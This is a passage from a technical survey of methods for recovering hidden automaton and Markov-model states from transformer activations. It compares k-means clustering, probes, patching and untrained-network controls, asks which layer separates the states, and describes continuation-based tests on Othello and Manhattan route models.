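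X compares three emission matrices, each with four states and six symbols, which make the states easy, moderately hard or very hard to observe. All four states are equally likely at the start. If the first symbol is symbol 1, the belief that the process is in state 1 rises from 25% to 83% in the easy case, 60% in the medium case and 35% in the hard case.

The transformers have two layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream and learn to predict the next symbol. X used five random seeds, took vectors from one site in the residual stream, and ran k-means with k = 4.

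### From clusters to a transition matrix

If N(m, n) counts how often a vector in cluster m comes directly before one in cluster n, the estimated transition matrix is

T̂_mn = N(m, n) / Σ_n′ N(m, n′).

This differs from the estimate for a DFA, which needs separate counts for every symbol. To compare T̂ with T, one must also decide which cluster stands for which state. There are 24 ways to pair four clusters with four states, and X uses the true states to choose the pairing. The score is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between matching rows, averaged over the states:

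D = ¼ · Σ_i Σ_j T_ij · log(T_ij / T̂_ij).

It is zero if the estimate is exact. A matrix with 0.25 in every entry, which contains no information about the process, scores 0.367.

A low score means little unless it is compared with the score of a uniform matrix. An earlier version of the paper used six other families of hidden Markov models and networks of width 128. Its best score, 0.027, came from a family in which every state was about equally likely to follow every other, so a uniform matrix would have scored almost exactly zero. In the family with ambiguous emissions, k-means scored 0.441 and a uniform matrix would have scored 0.436, so the clusters recovered nothing.

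The current version adds a control that shuffles the cluster labels, which destroys their order in time, and another that repeats the analysis on a network with random weights.

| Source of the transition matrix | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.36–0.38 | 0.36–0.38 | 0.36–0.38 |
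| Uniform matrix | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.367 |

The shuffled scores are close to the uniform score because shuffling removes the order. Every row of T̂ then contains only the overall cluster frequencies, which are near 0.25 if the clusters are similar in size.

### What the untrained transformer changes

In the easy case, training accounts for hardly any of the result. The trained network's clusters remove 69% of the uniform matrix's error, but the untrained network's clusters remove 67%. Shuffling removes almost none, so with only the shuffled control, the result would look like a clear success.

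Random weights can do this well because the visible symbols already indicate the hidden states. An untrained transformer assigns each symbol a random vector, which the residual stream carries through the layers. Positions with the same current symbol therefore tend to have similar vectors, so k-means groups them together. In the easy case, these groups roughly match the states. Guessing state 1 after symbol 1 or 2, state 2 after symbol 3, state 3 after symbol 4 and state 4 after symbol 5 or 6 is correct at least 66% of the time, however common each state is. Transitions between these groups of symbols give a blurred copy of T.

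A result in the earlier version fits this explanation. In that version's own easy family, clustering a trained network's embeddings, before any attention, gave a divergence of 0.311. Clustering after the second layer gave 0.265, and a uniform matrix gave 0.436. Almost three quarters of the improvement over the uniform matrix was therefore there before the network had combined information from different positions.

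Training has a visible effect only in the medium case, where it lowers the divergence from 0.271 to 0.221. Even there, the untrained network improves on the uniform matrix by about two thirds as much as the trained network does. In the hard case, neither network's clusters recover much, and the untrained network scores slightly better.

A plausible reason is that training can help only if earlier symbols add information about the hidden state that the latest symbol lacks. In the easy case, the latest symbol is usually enough. In the hard case, no state emits any symbol with a probability above 0.25, so even a long history gives little information. The medium case lies between the two, so a network that has learned to combine weak evidence from several symbols has an advantage.

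Two decades earlier, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková had found the same problem in recurrent networks. Their paper, *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that k-means finds meaningful clusters even in untrained networks, where prefixes with the same recent symbols lie close together. They argued that any extraction from a trained network should be compared with one made before training. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) controlled for recent symbols directly by feeding language models sequences in which each symbol depended at most on the previous one.

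### Accuracy and the Bayes ceiling

No observer could reach 100% accuracy, so X reports two other figures to compare with the share of positions whose cluster matches the true state. The first is the Bayes ceiling, which is the accuracy of an ideal observer. The second is the accuracy of a probe, a classifier trained on the vectors with the true states as labels.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
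| Bayes ceiling | 0.557 | 0.517 | 0.380 |
| Probe | 0.551 | 0.512 | 0.370 |
| k-means clusters | 0.491 | 0.432 | 0.291 |

The ceiling of 0.557 must concern a state whose symbol the observer has not yet seen, presumably the one that will emit the next symbol, because the simple rule above identifies the current state at least 66% of the time. Even an observer who knew the current state exactly would guess the upcoming state correctly only about 62% of the time. Always guessing the third state, the most common one, would be right about 37% of the time.

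The clusters close about two thirds of the gap between that guess and the ceiling in the easy case, and about two fifths in the medium case. In the hard case they do worse than the guess. This can happen because the pairing gives each state its own cluster, so the clusters cannot all be matched to the most common state.

The probe comes within 0.01 of the ceiling every time, so the vectors contain nearly everything an ideal observer could know about the state. k-means loses some of this information because it groups vectors mainly by their largest differences, which may reflect the current symbol or its position in the string. A probe can pick out smaller differences because it is trained on the state labels.

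The earlier version also ran k-means on the ideal observer's beliefs, to measure how much the method loses when the vectors contain only beliefs. In a family whose states tend to persist, clustering the beliefs gave a divergence of 0.050, while clustering the network's vectors gave 0.388, so dividing a continuum into four clusters was not the main source of error there. With ambiguous emissions, however, clustering the exact beliefs gave an average divergence of 0.565, which is worse than that of a uniform matrix, and the results varied widely between seeds.

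### Swapping vectors within and between clusters

Clusters can match the states without influencing the network's behavior. To test for influence, X replaces the vector at one position with a vector from another sequence and measures how much the predicted next-symbol probabilities change, again as a divergence. The donor vector comes from either the same cluster or a different one.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
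|---|---|---|---|
| Donor from the same cluster | 0.0087 | 0.0073 | 0.0010 |
| Donor from a different cluster | 0.2356 | 0.0795 | 0.0030 |
| Ratio | 27 | 11 | 3 |

In the easy and medium cases, swaps between clusters change the prediction much more than swaps within a cluster, which leave it almost unchanged. In the hard case, even swaps between clusters have little effect, because the network predicts nearly the same thing after every prefix.

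Some of this contrast is unavoidable because k-means groups nearby vectors. Swapping in a donor from the same cluster therefore changes the vector less, and smaller changes usually have smaller effects on the output. A smooth cloud of vectors cut into four arbitrary regions would show the same pattern. Comparing donors at equal distances from the original vector, some inside its cluster and some outside, would show whether the cluster boundaries matter.

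The ratio of 27 also doesn't resolve the doubt that the untrained control raises about the easy case. If the clusters mainly reflect the latest symbol, then swapping between clusters mainly exchanges one latest symbol for another, and a network that predicts well should respond to that. The swap therefore shows that the network uses what the clusters capture, but not that they capture a state computed from the whole prefix.

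### Forcing a cluster centre

Forcing also specifies what the new prediction should be. If the process is in state i, the probabilities for the next symbol are row i of the product TE. X replaces the vector at one position with the centre of the cluster paired with state i, and compares the network's prediction with that row. The main control uses the centre of a cluster paired with a different state.

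In the earlier version, the averages over all six families and three seeds per family were as follows.

| Vector used | Divergence from the target |
|---|---|
| Original vector | 0.196 |
| Centre of the matching cluster | 0.053 |
| Average over prefixes truly in state i | 0.074 |
| Average of all cluster centres | 0.147 |
| Centre with shuffled labels | 0.157 |
| Random vector | 0.167 |
| Centre of a wrong cluster | 0.206 |

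Inserting the right centre removes almost three quarters of the divergence, while inserting the wrong one removes none. The effect varies by process. In the persistent family, the right centre lowered the divergence from 0.358 to 0.068 and the wrong one raised it to 0.475. In the family with nearly uniform transitions, both gave 0.003, because there was almost nothing to change.

A cluster centre works better than the average over prefixes that were truly in the state. X's explanation is that the network's internal state resembles a belief about the hidden state more than the hidden label itself. Many prefixes that are in state i look as though they are in another state, and the network, like an ideal observer, represents them as probably being in that other state. Including them pulls the average towards the middle. k-means groups prefixes by what the network computes, so its centres stay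 further apart.

This experiment inserted the new vector after the second of two layers. Only a final normalisation and the output map follow, and no later position attends to the vector, so inserting a donor vector there produces the donor's own prediction. Inserting a cluster centre there can therefore show that it corresponds to the right next-symbol probabilities, but not that the network would go on to compute the right next state. Testing that would require inserting the vector lower in the network, feeding in several more symbols and checking the later outputs. Even then, a masked transformer could recover the original state from the earlier positions, whose vectors the experiment leaves unchanged.

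### Artificial vectors and causal tests

A cluster centre is an average, so it may not resemble the vector of any real prefix. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions, including one based on differences between means, move activations away from those a network normally computes. This shift can be harmless if later layers ignore it. It can also activate normally inactive pathways and still produce the expected output, which would make a false explanation look correct.

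Swaps avoid part of the problem because the donor is a vector the network computed. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes causal scrubbing, which resamples real activations for the same reason, to keep a test close to normal conditions. The risk is also smaller than usual in X's earlier forcing experiment, since so little of the network lies beyond the patched site. A test at a lower layer would be more informative, but the risk would be greater because more of the network would process any unnatural vector.

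Causal tests also need untrained controls. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) fitted a flexible function to decide which parts of a network's activations stand for which variable. Exchanging those parts gave nearly perfect results even in randomly initialised networks. This particular failure does not apply directly to X, because k-means is far less flexible and X fits no such function. X still needs an untrained control, however, because the true states decide which centre counts as the right one.

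### A sparse autoencoder did not help

The probe finds more than k-means does, and X tried to close this gap with a sparse autoencoder, but it did not help. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary. This might have helped if some of the directions corresponded to hidden states and the others absorbed the irrelevant variation.

Other results make this less surprising. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial vectors from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic of two settings, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions while explaining 71% of the variance. On language models, autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values scored almost as well as fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, for example). *Automated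 Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similarly close scores when the transformer itself is random. So even if a sparse autoencoder produced tidy states, it would need the same untrained control as k-means.

One can also build the discreteness into the network. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) fine-tunes transformers to pass their activations through a fixed set of codes, but this changes the network one set out to study.

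### How much depends on the known answer

X's procedure sets k to the true number of hidden states and names the clusters by pairing them with those states. Both steps require knowledge that someone studying an unknown process would not have. Choosing the best of 24 pairings makes any clustering, even a meaningless one, look slightly better than it is. The controls help account for this if they go through the same pairing.

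Setting k = 4 may also make the method perform worse. Six symbols and four states could produce up to 24 combinations. If the vectors group by symbol as well as by state, as in the recurrent network that Muškardin and colleagues describe, four clusters will inevitably mix states. Using more clusters would avoid this, but the clusters that belong to one state would then need to be merged. Minimisation does this for automata, but it has no equivalent for a transition matrix between hidden states, because the matrix's rows are estimates and two clusters from the same state will rarely have identical rows.

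X's result also comes from only one site in one small design, so the poor clusters there do not rule out better ones elsewhere in the same network.

### Carrying the test over to deterministic languages

In a regular language, the prefix determines the automaton's state. Allchin (2026) makes this point in *When Does Reward Teach State?* about agents acting in a hidden DFA. The agents see every symbol, so they have no irreducible uncertainty about the state and only need to compute and remember it. The Bayes ceiling on accuracy in recovering the state is therefore 100%, and any shortfall comes from the network or the clustering. The shortfall can come from the network even on a simple language. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models*, a nonlinear probe failed to separate all the states of one such language's automaton.

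The divergence is also simpler for a DFA, which needs one row for each pair of state and symbol. The correct row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its divergence is −log p, where p is the share of observed extensions that reach the right cluster. The divergence is 0.105 when p is 0.9, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. If every cluster matches its state, the divergence is zero and there are no determinism violations.

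The same untrained control applies here, but its strength depends on the language. In Grid_2, the last symbol alone determines the state, so k-means with k = 2 can return the correct automaton even for a network with random weights, as long as the network gives 0 and 1 different vectors. Finding the right states in a trained Grid_2 network is therefore no evidence of learning.

The language without 000 is a less extreme case. Clustering the 31 prefixes of up to four symbols by their last symbol, with the empty prefix in its own cluster, gives a purity of 0.74. Using the last two symbols where there are two raises it to 0.87. Both clusterings group 100, which is still in the language, with 1000, which is not. A purity of 0.87 from a trained network is therefore uninformative without the score of the same network with random weights.

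In the parity automaton, a 1 exchanges the two states and a 0 leaves both unchanged, so the last symbol of a long random string gives no information about the state. The same holds for every permutation automaton, in which no symbol sends two states to the same next state. Clusters that record only the last symbol would score at chance on these languages. A trained network whose clusters separated the states would therefore be much stronger evidence of state tracking here than on languages where the last symbol reveals the state.

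These languages are also hard for networks to learn. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal's transformers failed on one of them, Tomita 5. In Allchin's experiments, recurrent agents trained by reinforcement learning fell short of the state-recovery threshold on 86 of 103 permutation automata. So there is often no learned automaton to find in the languages where k-means could give the most convincing result.

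## Which layer separates the states

X's current results come from one site in a two-layer network, and Adriaensen and Maene's transformers had only one layer. Most of the evidence on deeper networks comes from probes, which are supervised readouts that researchers fit separately at each layer. High probe accuracy on held-out vectors shows that the layer contains the state in a form the probe can use, but clustering the same layer might still fail to find it.

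### Separable states and compact clusters

k-means assigns a vector x to the nearest centre. For a centre c, the squared distance is

‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² − 2c·x + ‖c‖².

In the squared distance from x to a centre c, the term ‖x‖² is the same for every centre, so the nearest centre is the one with the highest c·x − ½‖c‖². This score is linear in x, so if k-means with one cluster per state recovers the states exactly, a linear readout can too.

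The converse is false, since k-means can fail to recover states that a linear readout separates perfectly. Suppose that one coordinate separates two equally common states by a distance d, while a second, perhaps encoding prefix length, is independent of the state and uniformly distributed over a range of width w. Splitting the vectors by state leaves a variance of w²/12 within the clusters. Splitting them at the middle of the range leaves w²/48 + d²/4, which is smaller when w exceeds 2d. With k = 2, k-means then groups the prefixes by length, whereas a linear readout ignores the second coordinate and classifies every prefix correctly. If the coordinates are standardised, the split by state leaves slightly less variance than the split by length (1 against 1.25). But if two coordinates encode the length instead of one, the split by length again leaves less.

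Clustering can also separate states that a linear readout cannot. In the one-layer solution for Parity, prefixes of equal length are ordered by their number of 1s until the MLP block converts the count to parity. The 16 strings of length 4 have counts from 0 to 4, and the state alternates with each increase in the count. A single threshold classifies at most 11 of the 16 strings correctly, but k-means with k = 5 can produce five clusters that each contain prefixes from only one state.

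A readout finds only the states the researcher has labelled, so it cannot reveal an unexpected state or show that one state has split into several groups. It can also fit meaningless labels, because in d dimensions a linear classifier can reproduce any two-way labelling of d + 1 vectors in general position. The researcher must therefore test the readout on vectors that were not used to fit it.

An accurate readout does not show that the network uses the information. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines networks trained on balanced brackets, where the nesting depth serves as the state. Linear probes recover the depth early in training and still recover it on inputs unlike the training data, but removing the directions the probes use barely changes the network's behaviour.

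### Readouts from all layers combined

Li and Cotterell trained transformers to predict the next symbol in three regular languages. For each prefix, they joined the outputs of all attention and MLP blocks into one long vector. With the five layers and 64 dimensions they describe, this vector has 640 numbers. Their probe maps it linearly to a point in a plane and then to a state.

The states occupy separate regions of the plane for the languages LDP-1 and LDP-2, whose automata are partially ordered, but overlap for RDP-1, whose automaton can return to a state it has left. A nonlinear probe did not reach perfect accuracy on RDP-1 either. The networks had not fully learned this language; the best one predicted an allowed symbol 98.3% of the time, and the average over all runs was 73.6%.

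The RDP-1 automaton shows what the networks probably failed to track. Apart from the garbage state, it has three states:

- In W, it is waiting for an a. A b₀ here makes the string invalid.
- In A, it has just met that condition. A b₁ leads back to W, and a b₀ leads to B.
- In B, neither a nor b₁ may follow.

To distinguish W from A, the network must track whether an a or a b₁ came last. The loop between these two states makes the automaton not partially ordered. All three states allow different next symbols, so keeping them apart is useful for predicting the next symbol even in the last layer. The overlap is therefore not a harmless merging of states with the same label. The accuracy score partly hides the problem because an a is allowed in both W and A, so a network that confuses them can still be right by predicting an a.

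A linear readout of one layer is a linear readout of the combined vector with zero weight on the other layers. So if the combined readout fails on RDP-1, a readout of any individual layer must also fail. Success on LDP-1 and LDP-2 is less informative about location, because the states might be separable in one early layer, in every layer, or only in the combination.

### States that predict the same next symbol

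The theory allows a transformer's last layer to merge states with the same output, as long as the vectors in other layers keep them apart. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* is the closest test of this in a network trained to predict the next symbol, although its data come from hidden Markov models, not a DFA.

One of the processes, RRXOR, repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows where each group of three begins needs five states: one for the start of a group, two for the possible values of the first bit, and two for the possible values of the coming third bit. In three of these states, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and they differ only in what comes after that bit. An observer who has not yet worked out where the groups begin can also hold uncertain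 beliefs, which bring the total to 36 belief states.

Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the residual stream to the correct beliefs. For RRXOR, each layer on its own, including the last, represented the beliefs poorly. The regression recovered the beliefs well when fitted to the concatenated vectors of all layers. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched the true distances closely (R² = 0.95) but matched differences in next-symbol probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). The concatenation therefore separates beliefs that imply the same next-symbol probabilities.

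In a second process, Mess3, beliefs and next-symbol probabilities carry the same information. Individual layers represented the beliefs well, and the representation persisted to the last layer. We would expect this contrast with the first process if the last layer discards differences that do not affect the next symbol. But the layer-by-layer results give one regression error for all beliefs together and do not compare last-layer distances between beliefs with equal predictions. The merging of such beliefs is therefore a good explanation of the error, but the experiment did not measure it directly.

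Several layers together could separate states that no single layer separates. In the language without 000, one layer might distinguish q₀ from the other two accepting states, and another might distinguish q₁. Each layer alone would merge two of the states, but together they would identify all three. This would be a little surprising in a real transformer, because the residual stream often preserves a distinction made early. Concatenating the layers also gives the regression several times as many inputs, which lowers the error on the fitted data whether or not the layers complement each other. The held-out check that Shai and colleagues describe is for Mess3.

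A poor linear readout also doesn't prove that the information is missing. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes attention as moving information through the space of beliefs to build the final arrangement. On that account, intermediate activations might well contain only partly complete beliefs.

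Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, searched more systematically for states with the same answer and found none. Four-layer transformers received four numbers a, b, c and d, each from 0 to 15, and learned to output

y = (5z + d) mod 8, where z = (a + b + c) mod 16.

All three networks answered every test question correctly. Belay then fitted linear probes to one of them at five positions after each of the four layers, for a total of 20 sites.

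| Information about z | Best accuracy at any site | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 16 values | 23.80% | 6.25% |
| Remainder after division by 8 | 45.54% | 12.5% |
| Which of two values with the same remainder | 50.39% | 50% |

The merge in the last row also occurs in the minimal automaton. Adding 8 to z adds 40 to 5z, which leaves the remainder modulo 8 unchanged for every d. No continuation separates the two values, so by the Myhill–Nerode theorem they belong to one state, and the task doesn't require the network to distinguish them at any layer. The first row follows almost entirely from the other two, since a probe that gets the remainder right 45.54% of the time and picks between the two values at random would be right about 22.8% of the time.

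The second row is more interesting because an automaton that reads the numbers in order does need the remainder of z before it reads d. A linear probe could not reliably recover this remainder from any site. A transformer can skip this intermediate step, since it can attend to all four numbers and compute the answer from them at once. The remainder may also be present in a nonlinear form or spread over several sites. Because it probed only one network, Belay does not conclude that the remainder is absent.

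### Longer prefixes need deeper layers

If a network works out the state by combining ever longer blocks of symbols, the layer that separates the states should depend on the length of the prefix. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) tested this on permutations of three or five objects. Each symbol rearranges the objects, and the state is their current order, which gives 6 states for three objects and 120 for five. The models are trained to predict the state. Most experiments use Pythia-160M, a pretrained 12-layer language model, fine-tuned on sequences of 100 permutations.

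Li and colleagues first worked out what a probe should find under different algorithms. The table gives the longest prefix whose state would be available after a given number of layers.

| Layers completed | Updating the state symbol by symbol | Combining neighbouring blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 symbol | 1 symbol |
| 3 | 4 symbols | 8 symbols |
| 5 | 6 symbols | 32 symbols |
| 7 | 8 symbols | 128 symbols |
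| 12 | 13 symbols | 4,096 symbols |

An algorithm that needs the same number of layers for every length would instead make all states available at one layer.

Probe accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth, and deeper layers contained the states of much longer prefixes. This fits a network that combines blocks of symbols. In a second kind of experiment, Li and colleagues ran the network on a sequence with a changed first symbol and restored the original vectors of a prefix at one layer. The length of prefix they had to restore also grew roughly exponentially with depth. They found no evidence that the network updates its state one symbol at a time.

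The networks reached two different solutions, however. In one, the network builds the whole state by combining blocks. In the other, it first computes the permutation's parity, meaning whether the permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. A linear probe can read this parity from the early intermediate layers. At about the second layer, a probe for the full state of three objects gives the correct state a probability of one third, as expected if only the parity is available, since three states share each parity. Later layers compute the rest of the state, again by combining blocks of growing length.

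The order of the training data alone can determine which solution a network learns, so two networks with the same design and task may contain the same feature at different depths. In some networks of the first type, no layer encodes parity linearly, although the last layer identifies the full state. Each of the six states has only one parity, so grouping the vectors by state would still reveal it. Clusters may therefore reveal a feature even when a linear readout for it fails.

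Clustering a layer that is too shallow could be badly misleading on this task. After three layers, a vector in the idealised block-combining solution encodes the effect of the last eight permutations. Three objects allow six possible effects, so k-means might find six compact clusters, the same number as there are states. For prefixes longer than eight symbols, however, these clusters would not correspond to the states. The mistake would show up in the share of determinism violations. Each new symbol pushes the oldest permutation out of the block, and which permutation that was is random given the current cluster. The next vector would be equally likely to fall into any of the six clusters, so about five in six transitions would violate determinism.

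In networks that compute parity first, the six states form a triangular prism near the last layer. One triangular end contains the even states and the other contains the odd states, and three edges each connect an even state to an odd one. These pairings vary from network to network. k-means with k = 6 could find all six corners if the vectors of each state lie close together. With k = 3 and a short prism, it would probably merge each even state with its odd partner.

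Pictures like these show only part of the activation space. For one network of the other type, the three directions with the most variance accounted for 41.8% of the variance in the last-layer vectors, and the remaining variance would also affect k-means. With five objects, a three-dimensional projection of the penultimate layer shows only four clear clusters, determined by the position of the first object. The network has to output 120 different states, so they merge in the picture mostly because the projection leaves out the other directions.

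### Large pretrained models and the depth argument

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu argued that a transformer that updates a state step by step must push that state into deeper and deeper layers. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for this progression in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with a question about what one box contains. Both models are much larger than the networks in the clustering studies, and neither was specially trained for this task.

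In CodeLlama-13B, probes on the last position of the prompt could not recover the contents of all the boxes. For objects mentioned in the text, they identified the correct box less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes that only had to tell whether an object was in the queried box were almost 90% accurate, compared with about 50% by chance. The last position, where most clustering studies would take their vector, therefore encoded the answer to the question but not the full state of the boxes.

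Tang and colleagues then fitted probes for what the queried box contained before its last one or more changes. If the model applied the changes one after another, these earlier states should be readable in earlier layers than the final state. They found no consistent sign of this in either model. They conclude that the models gather the relevant information in parallel once the query appears.

This result is compatible with the depth argument. It suggests that these models avoid the problem by not updating step by step, but that this causes some mistakes. For example, they handle removal with a kind of tag that suppresses the removed object everywhere, which leads to errors that Tang and colleagues predicted and confirmed.

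The contrast with the permutation networks may come from the task. Tang and colleagues note that their prompts name every object that could be an answer, so a model can retrieve a name without computing intermediate states. A sequence of permutations does not allow this. Neither study found layer-by-layer updating, in which the state would appear one layer deeper for each additional symbol, but only the permutation networks combined their inputs in blocks of growing length.

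Pretrained models can also track a hidden process that first appears in the prompt. Balcells and colleagues gave six open models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models and fitted a linear regression at every layer to predict the correct beliefs. The fit became good in the early to middle layers and remained so in later ones, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. For one of the models, the regression had 4,096 numbers per vector and only 1,000 positions to fit, so it could have reproduced almost any beliefs on those positions. The evidence is its accuracy on 4,000 other positions and the very low scores with shuffled beliefs.

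They also trained a linear map from each layer to the next-symbol probabilities. In most cases these maps predicted the process better than the model's output did. This suggests that the output does not use all the information in the activations, although the comparison favours the maps because they were trained on the true probabilities.

### Replacing the state in the MLP blocks

A readout can show that several layers contain the state without showing which of them matter for the output. Tamkin and colleagues changed the state directly in a four-layer transformer. Their machine has 100 states, each with ten equally likely successors, and the network reads the states' two-digit names one digit at a time. After fine-tuning, a codebook replaces the output of each MLP block and attention head with the most similar vector, or code, from a learned list. With one code per output, this is a form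 of clustering that the network learns together with its task.

In the last three MLP blocks, some codes activated almost only at the second digit of one particular state. As detectors of that state, these codes had an average precision of 97.1%. Tamkin and colleagues then replaced the active codes with those of another state and compared the network's next-digit probabilities with those appropriate to the new state. Changing the codes in all MLP blocks moved the network's probabilities almost entirely to those for the new state. Changing the codes in a single MLP block, or in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect.

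The information that determines the next digit seems to lie in several MLP blocks. If only one block changes, the others still supply the old state. However, the codebooks act on what each block adds to the residual stream, not on the stream itself, so the experiment does not show which layer's prefix representations would form the best clusters.

The task is also easier than tracking the state of most automata, because the last two digits spell out the current state, so a network can identify it without using earlier digits. The codebooks also weakened the network, reducing the share of generated transitions that were valid from 96.77% to 63.65% in the version that Tamkin and colleagues analysed.

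*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) also points to a late MLP block, since it classifies neurons in GPT-2 small's last MLP block by transition rule. In that setup, however, the model writes intermediate states as text and can read them back.

### Where each design puts the states

The studies disagree about the best layer partly because they use different training tasks and different tests.

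| Study | Task | Where the readout or intervention finds the states |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Cotterell | Next symbol, partially ordered automata | In all sublayers combined |
| Shai and colleagues, Mess3 | Next symbol, hidden Markov model | In individual layers, including the last |
| Shai and colleagues, RRXOR | Next symbol, hidden Markov model | Only in all layers combined |
| Belay | Final answer, modular arithmetic | At none of 20 sites |
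| Li and colleagues | State prediction, permutations | In deeper layers for longer prefixes, with parity sometimes early |
| Tang and colleagues | Questions about boxes, pretrained models | Queried box only, with no layer order among its earlier states |
| Balcells and colleagues | Next symbol in a prompt, pretrained models | From the early to middle layers onwards |
| Tamkin and colleagues | Next digit, 100-state machine | In the last three of four MLP blocks |

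For a network trained on state prediction, the last layer is the natural place to start, because it has to separate every state that the network labels correctly. There is less reason to choose the last layer when the network is trained on next-symbol prediction. Some of the best evidence for an intermediate layer comes from outside regular languages. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) trains transformers on data with a hidden tree structure and probes for the tree's variables. The probes reach their full accuracy by the middle layer, and the second half of the network refines the next-symbol prediction. If transformers process regular languages in a similar way, the middle layers should separate states that the last layer may merge.

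No published study appears to have clustered every layer of a transformer trained on a regular language. Zhang and colleagues take their vectors from the last layer, as do Adriaensen and Maene. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) counts a transformer's states without a readout, which few studies have attempted. It follows a one-layer transformer as it learns modular subtraction. In the attention matrix, the number of states rises and then falls as states merge, but the hidden vectors show no clear merging. Because the model has only one layer and the task is of a different kind, this result cannot settle where an automaton's states would appear, but it suggests that a transformer's states may not merge in the residual stream.

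Clustering each layer separately would need little extra computation, since a single pass already provides the vectors of every layer. The permutation results suggest scoring short and long prefixes separately, because a layer can separate the states of one group and mix those of the other. The RRXOR results suggest also clustering the concatenated layers. This may be harder for k-means than for a linear readout, because the squared distance between concatenated vectors is the sum of the squared distances in each layer, so irrelevant variation in the other layers can obscure a difference between states that appears in only one.

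## Merging and splitting measured from outputs and neurons

Clustering compares the vectors that a network computes for two prefixes. One can instead compare the network's predictions after each prefix, which requires no choice of layer or number of clusters. Vafa and colleagues derived two such tests from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, one for split states and one for merged states. Other work examines which neurons respond to a state, or which states cannot be distinguished from a network's outputs.

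### Comparing continuations

The tests treat a trained network as if it defined a language. The network accepts a continuation of a prefix if it gives every symbol in the continuation a probability above a threshold ε, normally 0.01. For prefixes s₁ and s₂, the network's boundary is the set of continuations that it accepts after s₁ but not after s₂, each cut off at the first symbol that it rejects after s₂. The tests compare this boundary with the true automaton's boundary for the same prefixes.

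In the compression test, both prefixes lead to the same state, so the true boundary is empty. The pair scores 1 if the network's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise. In the distinction test, the prefixes lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂. Precision is the share of the network's boundary that is valid after s₁ and invalid after s₂.

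In the language of strings that don't contain 000, the prefixes 1 and 10 lead to states q₀ and q₁. The true boundary between these states contains only the continuation 00. A network that always allows both symbols accepts 00 after either prefix, so its recall is 0. Its compression score is perfect because it treats all prefixes alike, which means it has merged the states completely. If another network accepts 00 after 1 but wrongly rejects it after 001, which also leads to q₀, then the prefixes 1 and 001 fail the compression test and the network has split q₀.

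These scores do not correspond exactly to clusters, however. If q₀ is split into one cluster for even-length prefixes and another for odd-length prefixes, but both allow the same continuations, the compression score is still 1. The test therefore does not detect the splits that minimisation would repair. Recall can also fall without any merging. A network that wrongly rejects 00 after the prefix 1 misses the boundary, and so does one that accepts 00 after both prefixes. The recall score does not distinguish these two errors.

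Computing the network's full boundary would take far too long, so Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations from the network after s₁ and check each one after s₂. The pair fails if any continuation fails, which makes the compression test strict. If each continuation independently had a 2.3% chance of failing, the score would fall to 0.5.

### Othello and the streets of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to two transformers that other researchers had trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, one on championship games and the other on synthetic games. They also trained three transformers of their own on routes through Manhattan. Each route lists a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. The state consists of the current intersection and the destination. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic,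 and the third on random walks.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Manhattan, untrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
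| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on synthetic games passes both tests almost perfectly. The championship network fails the compression test for almost every board, so it treats two openings that reach the same board as different positions. It probably doesn't merge different boards on a large scale, even though its recall of 0.27 seems to suggest merging. A network that merged boards on that scale would tend to do the same thing after different openings, so its compression score would be well above zero.

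The test's probability threshold could also explain both numbers. Strong players avoid bad moves, so a network that imitates them may give many legal moves a probability below 1%, and the test counts those moves as rejected. The network would miss much of the true boundary without confusing any boards. But the threshold does not explain everything. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of each network's moves with random legal ones, 5% of the championship network's games remained legal throughout, compared with 97% for the network trained on synthetic games.

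The random-walk network is the clearest case of splitting without merging. It distinguishes different states essentially every time, but for half of the states it fails to treat two routes to the same state alike. Single-symbol continuations do not reveal this failure, because the network's compression score on them is 100%. After two routes to the same intersection, the network allows the same next turns, but its predictions of which turns are possible later differ.

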